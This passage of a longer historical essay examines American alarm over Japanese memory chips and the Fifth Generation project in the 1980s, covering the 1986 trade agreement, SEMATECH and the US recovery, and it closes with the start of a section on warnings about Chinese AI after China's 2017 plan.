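The last two rows differ because IBM, then the world's largest chip maker, made chips only for its own computers. In 1986 Japan narrowly overtook the United States if only chips made for sale are counted, but it was still 11 points behind when all chips are included. The Board preferred the first measure because military contractors bought most of their chips from firms that made them for sale. It also put the American share of DRAMs at under 5 per cent, excluding IBM. In one passage, it applied that figure only to the newest generation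 of DRAMs.

Japanese chips were also better. In about 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported far fewer defects in 16K chips from its Japanese suppliers than from its American ones. American chip makers angrily denied this at first. By the time they conceded it, customers were moving long-term contracts to Japan. Japanese factories also had higher yields, meaning more of the chips on each silicon wafer worked, which lowered the cost of each working chip.

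Most American firms left the DRAM business during the slump of 1985. Sales of personal computers dipped, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3 in little more than a year. Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) gave up DRAMs for other products. Fifteen American companies had once made the 4K chip, but only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small firm in Idaho, were left making DRAMs for sale.

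Japanese firms also lost money and laid off workers in 1985. A federal working group calculated that weak demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chip companies' revenue that year, and lost market share caused the rest.

### Why Japanese firms won

American chip makers put much of the blame on the Japanese government. Between 1976 and 1979 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave $200 million, plus interest-free loans, to a joint research programme on very large-scale integration, or fitting more circuits onto a chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba worked together on manufacturing methods and then competed to sell the products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, claimed that Japanese government aid of all kinds totalled between $507 million and $2 billion from 1976 to 1982.

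Irwin considers the Japanese government's support modest. In 1986 the US government spent about ten times as much on semiconductor research, though mostly for military purposes. The joint programme probably helped more by sparing five companies from duplicating each other's basic research than through its size.

Patient capital, or money from investors who can wait years for a return, probably mattered more. American firms cut investment during the recession of 1974–75 and could not fill their orders when demand surged in 1977. Japanese firms had new factories ready and sold 16K chips to the customers American firms had to turn away. The same happened with 64K chips after the recession of 1981–82. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese chip makers spent an average of 28 per cent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16 per cent for American ones.

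Most Japanese chip makers were divisions of large electronics companies with close ties to a bank, which often owned shares and could keep lending through a slump. The typical American chip company was smaller and made little besides chips. Its shares turned over completely every six to nine months on average, so its owners had little reason to care about a factory that would pay off in five years. But the Defense Science Board noted that many American firms had used the profitable years of 1983 and 1984 to pay off debt, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. The strong dollar of the early 1980s also made American chips more expensive abroad.

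The most heated accusation was dumping, which means selling exports below cost or below their price at home. The US Commerce Department measured dumping by how far a chip's fair value exceeded its American price, as a percentage of that price. It found an average margin of about 21 per cent for Japanese 64K chips and a preliminary margin of about 40 per cent for larger DRAMs.

However, the department's estimate of fair value included a profit of at least 8 per cent. If a chip cost $1.00 to make, a sale at $1.05 would count as dumping even though the seller made money. Only one Japanese firm supplied profit figures that the department could verify, and it had earned more than 8 per cent on 64K chips in the first half of 1985.

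Once a chip factory exists, each extra chip costs very little to make, so firms keep producing in a slump and prices collapse. Irwin points out that this can happen without any plan to drive competitors out of business. The Defense Science Board, which wanted to help the American industry, thought there was evidence of dumping but said it was "probably not the predominant" cause of the industry's decline.

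### The Fifth Generation project

Japan announced a plan to lead the world in AI while its companies were winning the market for memory chips. MITI presented the Fifth Generation computer project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The next year it opened a research institute, ICOT, with engineers from eight electronics companies. Earlier generations of computers had differed mainly in their hardware, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages.

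The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Ann is Carl's grandmother because Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carl's. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. Within ten years, MITI wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion a second by having many processors work at once.

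The best-known American warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan might dominate the computer industry and gain great economic power from it, and they wanted an American national centre for the same kind of research. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He understood the technology well, but he also stood to gain from American excitement about it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck for believing too many of the field's promises.

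The warnings about memory chips described sales that had already happened, but in 1983 the Fifth Generation was a plan with a few dozen researchers. It was also a public plan, so the uncertainty was different from that over Soviet missiles. Better intelligence about Japan would not have shown whether anyone could build such a machine. (The project ended without producing the computers its planners had described.)

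DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that Eisenhower's administration had set up as ARPA after Sputnik, responded in October 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency planned to spend $600 million over five years on AI, faster computers and better chips. It would demonstrate the technology in a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help Navy officers command a carrier group.

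DARPA's managers already wanted a larger computing programme, and the Japanese project helped them persuade Congress to pay for it. Part of the policy predated the alarm, as with the education bill after Sputnik. The policy also only partly addressed the alarm, since a self-driving Army vehicle would do little to help American companies sell computers.

American companies responded by forming a consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data, brought the firms together in 1982. MCC began work in Austin, Texas, the next year under Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. Its members shared the cost of long-term research on software, chip packaging, design tools and AI. In one project, Cyc, researchers tried to give computers common sense by typing in everyday facts one at a time.

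Competitors that did research together risked breaking antitrust law. Congress reduced this risk in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act, which made it easier for chip makers to form a consortium in 1987.

### From memory chips to military superiority

In December 1985 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board whether American forces were becoming dependent on foreign chips. Norman Augustine, the president of the weapons maker Martin Marietta, led the task force, which heard more than 50 presentations in ten months. Its report, published in February 1987, made an eight-step argument that began with weapons, moved to chips and returned to weapons. The last column of the table below separates the evidence from the forecasts.

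| Step | Support that the Board gave | What kind of claim it was |
|---|---|---|
| American forces need better technology to win | Soviet forces were larger | Established policy, with evidence |
| Electronics adds more to military strength than any other technology | It took about 35 per cent of Pentagon spending on research and procurement | Judgement, with evidence |
| Chips decide who leads in electronics | Examples from aircraft, ships and missiles | Judgement, with evidence |
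| High-volume production decides who leads in chips | DRAMs were the hardest chips to make competitively, and other chips used the same methods | Theory |
| High-volume production depends on commercial customers | The military bought less than 10 per cent of chips by value | Evidence |
| American firms are losing high-volume production | Their falling share of DRAMs | Evidence |
| Leadership in chip technology will soon move abroad | One study found Japan ahead in seven of ten key technologies | Forecast, with some evidence |
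| American forces will depend on foreign technology within ten years | About 3 per cent of the chip types in ten Air Force space systems were foreign | Forecast |

Most of the argument depended on the theory that high-volume production decides who leads in chips. The Board reasoned that firms learned how to manufacture by making huge numbers of identical chips, which also paid for the next generation. If American firms stopped mass-producing chips, American suppliers of chip-making equipment would lose their customers, and even the best chip designers would need Japanese equipment. This was plausible, but by the Board's own account the United States still led in microprocessors and custom chips, which depended more on design. Intel had just stopped making DRAMs, a type of memory chip, and was betting that it could keep its lead without them. If American firms could do that, losing DRAMs would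 matter much less.

The Board made a similar forecast about computers. Japanese chip makers also built computers, and they supplied all the memory in the latest American supercomputers from Cray Research. The Board guessed that these firms would keep their newest chips for their own machines and sell Cray the previous generation, because it thought this would be a logical strategy.

The report called the military's dependence on foreign technology "modest today" and considerably lower than many industry experts had projected. This was only partly reassuring, because the weapons then in production had been designed in the 1970s and early 1980s, when American firms still led. For the newest systems, the report gave a much higher figure, with up to "several tens of percent" of the chips made, or packaged and tested, abroad. But American companies had been sending their own chips to Southeast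 Asia for assembly since the early 1970s, so this figure overstates how much the military relied on foreign technology.

The military rival was still the Soviet Union, which the Board thought was about five years behind the United States in chip production. Even with Japan's second-best chips, American forces would have had better electronics than Soviet forces. Losing the lead in chips would have been dangerous only if Japan cut off supplies in a crisis or if Soviet agents found it easier to get advanced technology from Japan than from the United States, and the Board worried about both.

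The industry had a large part in the report. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, advised the task force, as did senior managers from IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola and AT&T. The main recommendation was to give about $200 million a year to a consortium of American chip makers. But the task force rejected the industry's favourite explanation for its troubles. Its members thought that Japan had made "a sound business decision" by setting a long-term goal and organising companies, universities and government around it, and that the United States could have done the same.

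### The coalition

American chip makers took almost a decade to win over Washington. Executives from five companies founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977. When some of them told Jimmy Carter's trade representative, Robert Strauss, that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly replied, "So?" In 1982 Ronald Reagan's trade representative, William Brock, advised the association against filing a formal complaint, because American firms still had about twice Japan's share of the world chip market.

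By 1985 the American chip industry was losing money and the United States had a large trade deficit. Congress was threatening to pass a law that would force the president to punish countries with large trade surpluses. Reagan's officials wanted to show that they could open foreign markets instead, and American chip makers were asking for better access to the Japanese market.

American firms that sold chips, such as Micron and Intel, wanted higher import prices, while IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which bought many chips, wanted low ones. Both groups could support asking for access to the Japanese market, which is partly why the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a complaint about it in June 1985. Ten days later Micron, which was not a member, filed a dumping complaint against Japanese firms. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed another in September.

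Support in Congress came from both parties. California's senators, the Democrat Alan Cranston and the Republican Pete Wilson, supported the chip industry, and 20 other members from both parties lobbied the administration on its behalf. In May 1986 the House voted 408 to 5 to recommend action against Japan if talks failed. Democrats such as Richard Gephardt of Missouri worried mainly about factory jobs, while many Republicans cared more about defence. Chip workers said little in the dispute, perhaps because most could find similar work elsewhere in the electronics industry.

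The Pentagon was divided and stayed neutral in the trade dispute. The Defense Science Board wanted to rebuild the American chip industry, but other officials preferred cheap Japanese chips and good relations with an ally. The National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy, opposed trade action against Japan.

A research consortium was easier to agree on because it would not raise chip prices. IBM had opposed dumping duties, but by early 1987 it was leading the campaign for a consortium, Tech Monitor reported. Augustine and Noyce testified on 3 March, according to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987). In October, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987) repeated the forecast that American forces would depend on foreign suppliers within ten years.

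American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment opposed the 1985 complaint because Japanese orders were keeping them in business. An analyst at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, agreed that the military was too dependent on foreign electronics but thought the Pentagon was the wrong body to rescue the industry (McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*).

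### What the coalition obtained

Japanese and American negotiators reached the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement on 30 July 1986. The United States suspended its dumping cases, and Japan agreed to stop its firms from selling chips too cheaply in the American market. Every three months the Commerce Department would set a minimum price for each Japanese company, based on that company's costs. Both governments also agreed on the need to prevent dumping in other countries, but the agreement did not specify what Japan had to do about it.

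The most controversial term was in a secret letter, in which Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese chip market within five years. Their share at the time was 8.5 per cent. American officials treated the 20 per cent figure as a promise, but Japanese officials said they had guaranteed nothing.

The agreement soon raised computer makers' costs. Their trade association had supported the 1985 complaint because it could not see how better access to the Japanese market would hurt its members. By late September 1986, the first minimum prices had almost doubled the American price of a 256K chip. The association then complained that its members might have to move production abroad. Under Olson's theory of collective action, computer makers should have checked the chip makers' claims from the start, but they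 did so only after prices rose.

Japanese chips were still cheaper in the rest of Asia. In March 1987 the CIA lured salesmen from the Japanese firm Oki into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The Senate voted 93 to 0 that month to urge Reagan to enforce the agreement. On 17 April he put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were a response to dumping in other countries, and those on the remaining $165 million were a response to the lack of progress on access to the Japanese market. He lifted the tariffs over dumping by November, but those over market access stayed in force until 1991.

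Officials also stopped Fujitsu from buying Fairchild Semiconductor, one of Silicon Valley's oldest chip makers. Fujitsu agreed in October 1986 to buy most of the company for roughly $200 million, but withdrew in March 1987, without a formal order, after Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected. Fairchild already belonged to a foreign-controlled company, Schlumberger. In 1988 Congress gave the president explicit power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

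In 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, had secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg had helped with the sale, which broke Western rules on exports to communist countries. Some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to say how much difference the machines made. But the case seemed to confirm the Defense Science Board's fear that Soviet agents could get advanced technology through Japan.

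Several Republican members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban the company's products for at least two years. American firms that used Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban. The final law, passed in 1988, barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years but only stopped federal agencies from buying most of its parent company's products.

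The consortium the Board had proposed became SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology. Fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel, Texas Instruments and Micron, formed it in 1987. Congress provided $100 million a year through the Pentagon, half what the Board had recommended, and the companies matched it. SEMATECH was to develop manufacturing methods that all its members could use. Like MCC, it was based in Austin.

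### Fear of Japan and fear of the Soviet Union

Fear of Japan outlasted the trade fight of 1987. In a Gallup poll in early 1989, 58 per cent of Americans named Japan as the world's leading economic power and 29 per cent named the United States, according to the Pew Research Center's *Spring 1990 Political Update* (1990). The American economy was in fact nearly twice as large as Japan's. The Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan* reported that pollsters also interviewed about 250 officials, executives and investors, who were more likely to think the United States was ahead.

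In a poll taken before the revolutions in eastern Europe in late 1989, 68 per cent of Americans considered Japan's economy a more serious threat than the Soviet military, according to The Holmes Report's *Japan Inc Meets Our Town USA* (1990). *1990 Chicago Council Survey*, by Rielly, Cohen and colleagues, found the same ranking among the public and among political and business leaders. Only a third of the public still called Soviet military power a critical threat.

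These comparisons partly reflect how much less Americans feared the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, so Japan could have moved to the top of the list without anyone becoming more worried about it. Heale's *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009) gives the end of the Cold War as one reason for the hostility to Japan, along with Reagan's economic policies, party politics and the press. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who called Japan an economic threat fell from 77 per cent in 1991 to 24 per cent in 2016.

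## How Japan's lead ended and what American policy contributed, 1988–2000

Around 1988 Japanese firms sold more than half of the world's chips, according to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025). The American share had fallen from 57 to 40 per cent in a little over a decade, according to *How America outcompeted Japan* (Frey, 2025). By 1992 American firms were slightly ahead again, and by 1997 they had regained about half of world sales, by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count. Few of them went back to making DRAMs, and Japanese firms lost much of that market during the 1990s, mainly to South Korean firms.

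### How American firms recovered

Many American chip makers shared the Defense Science Board's fear that firms that didn't make DRAMs would fall behind in making other chips, and they called the DRAM the industry's "process driver".

This fear proved groundless, according to Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (1999). American firms were behind in CMOS, the type of circuit that came to dominate the industry, but they caught up by making logic chips and other kinds of memory. Proponents of the process-driver theory had thought the benefits of high-volume production were special to DRAMs. Microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, also sold in large numbers once personal computers did. They needed more layers of wiring than memory chips, which gave American firms practice in a difficult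 part of manufacturing.

Intel gained the most from this change. After giving up DRAMs, it ended agreements that let other companies use its microprocessor designs and brought out new models faster. By 1994 it was the largest chip maker in the world, with sales of $9.85 billion, about $1 billion more than NEC. American companies made about two-thirds of the world's microprocessors and related chips that year, and Japanese companies 29 per cent.

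Memory chips were still a larger business than microprocessors, but their sales were growing more slowly. The market shares that Langlois and Steinmueller give imply that open-market sales of memory chips rose from about $12 billion in 1988 to $32 billion in 1994, while sales of microprocessors and related chips rose from about $7 billion to $24 billion. Buyers could also switch easily between DRAM suppliers, but they could not easily replace an Intel processor because their software depended on it.

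American computer makers helped by settling on common standards, so one company's software and parts worked in another's machines. Large Japanese electronics firms sold personal computers that were incompatible with each other. They had also put much of their effort into competing with IBM in mainframes, the large central computers that were losing ground to personal computers. Between 1989 and 1994, chips bought for computers in North America rose from 15 to 24 per cent of world chip sales by value. Chips bought for consumer electronics in Japan, a market in which Japanese chip makers were strong, fell from 13 to 10 per cent.

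Many new American firms designed chips without owning a factory. They sent their designs to foundries, companies that make chips for others, and by 1996 Taiwanese foundries were handling 40 per cent of these firms' output. Japanese manufacturers also took such work but asked for detailed knowledge of the products, and Negrine and colleagues report that American designers feared these manufacturers would copy their chips. The charter of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC barred it from selling its own chips, so its customers had less reason to fear copying.

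In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the American chip industry "too fragmented" and recommended consolidation. Small firms were a disadvantage when competition depended on building huge DRAM factories, but more useful when it depended on trying many designs. The mid-1980s were the worst years for established chip companies and the most productive period up to then for founding new ones.

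American factories also improved. Between 1986 and 1991, the share of chips that worked rose from 60 to 84 per cent in American factories and from 75 to 93 per cent in Japanese ones, according to a government study that Langlois and Steinmueller cite. If a wafer cost the same to process in both countries, each working American chip cost 25 per cent more than a Japanese one in 1986 and 11 per cent more in 1991. American manufacturing was still worse, but the gap had become too small to cancel out an advantage in design.

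Japanese firms also had trouble at home. A dollar bought 240 yen in 1985 and 127 in late 1992, which made Japanese exports more expensive. Share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and banks cut their lending. Japanese chip makers had beaten American ones partly by borrowing to build factories during downturns, which now became harder. Japan's economic slump cannot explain the whole reversal, because American firms had stopped losing ground before its worst effects arrived.

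### South Korean firms in memory chips

South Korean companies spent nearly $1.2 billion entering the chip industry in 1984 and 1985, just as the market collapsed. They hired Korean engineers who had trained in the United States, and they kept investing. Their share of the world market for integrated circuits rose from 1.2 per cent in 1986 to 5.2 per cent in 1993, by which time Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

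The table below groups the ten largest DRAM makers by home country, using the company figures in Langlois and Steinmueller.

| Home country | DRAM sales, 1995 | DRAM sales, 1996 | Share of the ten firms' sales, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (5 firms) | $17.2 billion | $11.0 billion | 49% |
| South Korea (3 firms) | $13.0 billion | $8.4 billion | 37% |
| United States (2 firms) | $5.7 billion | $3.2 billion | 14% |

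South Korea had overtaken Japan in DRAMs by 1998. The ten firms' sales had dropped by 37 per cent in a single year, so the market Americans had feared losing was risky even for those who led it.

### What the trade agreement did

MITI enforced the minimum prices in the 1986 trade agreement by pressing Japanese companies to produce and export less. American negotiators had complained for years that MITI coordinated Japanese firms, and the agreement gave MITI a formal reason to coordinate them.

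DRAM prices normally fall quickly after a new chip appears. But Irwin found that the American price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, while prices under long-term contracts in Japan barely changed. He attributes the rise to both fast-growing demand for computers and the cuts in production. By this time, market prices were above the American minimum, so the minimum alone cannot explain them. The chip makers' association blamed collusion among Japanese producers, and many economists replied that the agreement had helped those producers collude.

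The agreement raised costs for American computer makers. The Brookings economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that it added more than $100 to the cost of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, which opposed renewing the agreement. Irwin cites rough calculations by Hufbauer and Elliott that American chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers $835 million. Hufbauer and Elliott also attributed about 2,300 American chip jobs to the agreement, or over $500,000 in buyer losses for each job. Another rough estimate is that one computer manufacturing job was lost for every job saved in DRAMs.

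Much of the money went to the companies that the agreement was supposed to restrain. Japanese producers made about $1.2 billion in profit on one type of DRAM in 1988 alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the price floor did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also paid less for memory than their foreign competitors did. They gained little from this because their computers sold poorly abroad for other reasons.

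High prices did not bring American firms back to DRAMs. In June 1989 several companies, including Intel and Hewlett-Packard, began planning a joint manufacturer called U.S. Memories. The plan collapsed in January 1990, after Apple and other large buyers declined to commit to buying its chips. Higher prices helped South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover. They had started building factories before 1986, so the agreement did not cause them to enter the market, but it made their early years more profitable. In 1992 Micron accused them of dumping too. The Commerce Department first proposed a duty of 87 per cent on Samsung's chips, based on Micron's information, then cut it to less than 1 per cent after Samsung supplied its own cost data.

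The agreement worked better at opening the Japanese market. Foreign firms raised their share there from 8.6 per cent in late 1986 to 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992, just above the disputed target. Irwin thinks MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and the American firms' larger presence in Japan probably account for most of the increase. He finds little support for the explanation that Japanese customers had begun to need more of the chips Americans made best.

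In 1989 computer makers formed their own lobby, which opposed the minimum prices. The chip makers agreed to drop them, and a new agreement in 1991 kept only the market-share target.

### What SEMATECH did

SEMATECH's members soon decided they did not want to share their best manufacturing methods with competitors, so the consortium turned instead to helping American companies that made chip-manufacturing equipment. Its spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Micron, LSI Logic and Harris left over the next two years, complaining that the consortium had abandoned its original purpose.

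Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two ideas about how SEMATECH might work. Companies tend to spend too little on research that their competitors can easily copy, so a consortium might commit them to spending more on it. Alternatively, members might spend less because sharing results kept them from duplicating each other's work. Only the first idea supplies an argument for a government subsidy, because companies already have a reason to save money on research.

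Irwin and Klenow collected financial data on 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, and compared research spending as a share of sales. Members' average spending rose from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, while other companies' average rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. Newer companies might have pushed up the later average for non-members, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual spending, its age and conditions in each year. After these adjustments, they estimated that SEMATECH membership reduced research spending by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points on 1991 sales of $20.7 billion came to about $300 million a year.

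This supports the idea that members shared research to save money, but it doesn't show that they learned as much as before. The adjusted estimates of productivity growth ranged from slightly below zero to almost 6 points a year, with margins of error too wide to tell whether SEMATECH had any effect. The sample also left out IBM and Motorola, two of the most important members, because chips were not their main business. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review for the National Academies, describes the effect on research spending as small and only marginally significant.

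SEMATECH's members were mostly satisfied. Intel estimated that it had saved $200–300 million through better manufacturing, while contributing about $17 million a year. Executives told the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, that SEMATECH had led them to buy more equipment from American suppliers. The office concluded in 1992 that such a consortium could improve an industry's technology. This is reasonable evidence that SEMATECH helped equipment makers, but the executives had an interest in keeping the programme because the government paid almost half its costs.

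Comparing members with other companies has a different weakness, because it misses benefits that both groups shared. If SEMATECH improved American equipment and every American chip maker could buy it, companies outside the consortium gained too. Members at first had a year's exclusive use of the equipment, but SEMATECH dropped that rule in 1991. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that they could measure only the difference between the two groups, so their study leaves open the strongest claim for SEMATECH, that it saved the whole industry's suppliers.

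Negrine and colleagues go further and call SEMATECH "pivotal" to the American recovery. They credit Robert Noyce, its first head, with ending its government funding and making the companies pay, but Congress renewed the subsidy in 1993, and SEMATECH announced only in 1994 that it would stop taking it. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that the recovery had begun before SEMATECH had produced many results. They think SEMATECH helped mainly by getting chip makers and equipment makers to work together more closely, and they explain the success of Japan's joint chip programme in the 1970s the same way.

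### The end of the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

MITI ended the main part of the Fifth Generation project in 1992. Its researchers had built prototype computers with hundreds of processors, some of which reached the low end of the original speed target. But the machines could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and they needed software written in an unusual programming language. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted a special machine for reasoning. MITI offered the project's software free to anyone.

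Langlois and Steinmueller judge that Japan's Fifth Generation project wrongly assumed AI was close to commercial use. Japanese computer makers did win customers from IBM in the 1980s, but they did so by steadily improving their manufacturing. Americans who warned about Japanese competition had focused more on the ambitious research plan, which achieved little, than on these routine improvements.

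DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ended in 1993, after about ten years and $1 billion. It had paid for work on parallel computers, speech recognition and a vehicle that could follow roads slowly in tests. None of its projects produced the broadly intelligent machines its planners had hoped for, and the Army did not get a self-driving vehicle usable in battle. The Japanese and American programmes had both expected AI to be useful too soon. If DARPA had been less eager to match Japan, the United States would probably have missed some good computer research but would not have lost a race, since Japan wasn't close to winning one.

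### Three explanations

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends most on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. They take decades to affect a whole economy, because businesses have to reorganise their work and train many people to use them. Ding thinks that people who worried about DRAMs focused on the wrong thing, because they assumed that a country becomes powerful by leading a new, fast-growing industry and taking most of its profits.

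Ding argues that Japan led in producing some electronic goods, while the United States was better at spreading computers through its economy. American universities trained large numbers of programmers and software engineers, including many who would never work for a leading chip company. Ding finds that wide adoption is also a better explanation than leadership in production for Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, and for the United States and Germany overtaking Britain in the second.

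Japan is a useful test because the two theories made different predictions in the late 1980s. If leadership in new industries decided economic power, Japan should have kept catching up. The test is less clear for the late 1990s, because by then the United States led both in using computers and in the most profitable parts of the computer industry. Part of American productivity growth in those years came from making chips and computers. Japan's banking crisis would also have slowed its economy no matter how well its companies used software.

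Frey gives more credit to competition. Under pressure from antitrust officials, IBM began selling software separately from its computers in the late 1960s, which made room for companies such as Microsoft. A government antitrust case broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly, in 1984. New companies could then raise money on the stock market and stay independent. Japan's large business groups made it easier for existing companies to cooperate but harder for new ones to enter. Frey concludes that the United States won through open competition and flexible supply chains, without relying on tariffs or favoured companies. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he likewise argues that the Soviet Union's central control could produce early successes such as Sputnik but discouraged the experiments that lead to later ones.

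Frey's comparison of antitrust enforcement is weaker than it looks, because it sets six criminal prosecutions in Japan over 42 years against 2,271 American antitrust cases of all kinds. The United States also used tariffs, minimum prices and a subsidised consortium against Japan, so he has to argue that these made little difference. Intel succeeded partly by restricting who could use its designs. South Korea is harder for Frey to explain, because its large companies had extensive government support and still beat Japanese firms in DRAMs. Open competition seems to explain the American lead in software and chip design much better than it explains who won in memory.

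Supporters of the 1986 and 1987 policies argue that they gave American chipmakers time. Memory chips provided up to 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Micron, which still makes DRAMs, might not have survived without the higher prices. Industry officials said the agreement raised profits on EPROMs, another type of memory chip, and that Intel used these profits to develop its microprocessors.

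The claim that the agreement helped Intel depends on what happened to EPROM prices. Langlois and Steinmueller write that EPROM prices rose much as DRAM prices did, while Irwin found no comparable increase, because American companies had never left the EPROM market and Japanese companies could not control it. If Irwin is right, the agreement gave Intel much less extra money. The case that it saved Micron is more convincing, but saving one DRAM maker is far less than reviving the American chip industry.

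### Which warnings came true

The warning about DRAMs was correct. Most American makers left the market for good, and ten years later the two large ones that remained had only 14 per cent of the leading firms' sales. Neither the trade agreement nor SEMATECH reversed this.

The forecast of a general defeat was wrong. It required Japan's lead in DRAMs to spread to other chips, then to computers and finally to military technology, and it failed mainly at the first step. American firms learned to manufacture well without DRAMs, and the personal computer gave them a market in which design mattered more than the lowest cost. Huntington pointed out that a warning can prevent what it predicts, and Congress and Reagan did act, but Washington's measures against Japan did little to bring about either change.

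The timing does not show that policy caused the recovery either. Congress and Reagan acted just after the slump of 1985, when the industry's sales were likely to improve whatever they did. Within a few years, the yen had risen sharply, demand had moved towards microprocessors, and the trade agreement and SEMATECH had both begun. Any of these could have helped, and the industry's total sales do not show how much each contributed. Comparing companies helps a little. After 1988, the average return on assets was almost unchanged, at 28 per cent, for the SEMATECH members that Irwin and Klenow studied, and rose slightly for other companies, from 17.6 to 19 per cent.

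The Defense Science Board was more accurate in expecting chip production to move abroad, although it expected the production to go to Japan. The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent by 2023, according to Campanella (2023), and by then Taiwan and South Korea made all the most advanced chips. American companies still designed many of these chips but had moved the manufacturing abroad themselves, under the same division of labour that helped them recover from Japanese competition.

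## Warnings about Chinese AI, from the 2017 plan to DeepSeek

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Japan had announced a similar ambition in 1981 with its Fifth Generation project, and Americans again took a rival's plan as a sign that they might fall behind. For the next seven years, the leading AI models came mostly from American companies. In January 2025 a small Chinese company called DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on tests of reasoning.

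### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

The plan followed a Chinese scare about American technology. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in all three games, which Chinese censors forbade websites to stream live. The State Council's plan came out less than two months later. Officials probably took longer than that to write it, so the second match was probably not the only cause.

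The plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. A target for 2030 is evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted, but it does not show how much progress they had made. Even so, Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls it a fixture of practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

Some figures from 2017 seemed to show China ahead. Its start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI that year, more than American ones for the first time. The Hudson Institute presents this as investors responding to the government's plan, but the plan appeared only midway through the year. The lead did not last. By 2021 China had nearly a fifth of the world's private investment in AI, a slightly broader measure. Projecting the 2017 share forward would have repeated the Air Force's mistake with the Bison bomber. China was stronger in research, with about a third of the world's AI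 journal papers and citations in 2021.

The same essay also warns that Chinese spending on generative AI would grow from 4.6 per cent of the world's AI investment in 2022 to 33 per cent, or about $13 billion, in 2027. Those figures imply a world total of only about $39 billion in 2027, but American companies alone were soon spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

### Companies and commissions, 2017–2021

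American companies quickly began using the warning in their lobbying, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows from 2017 onwards. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped American policy on Chinese AI.

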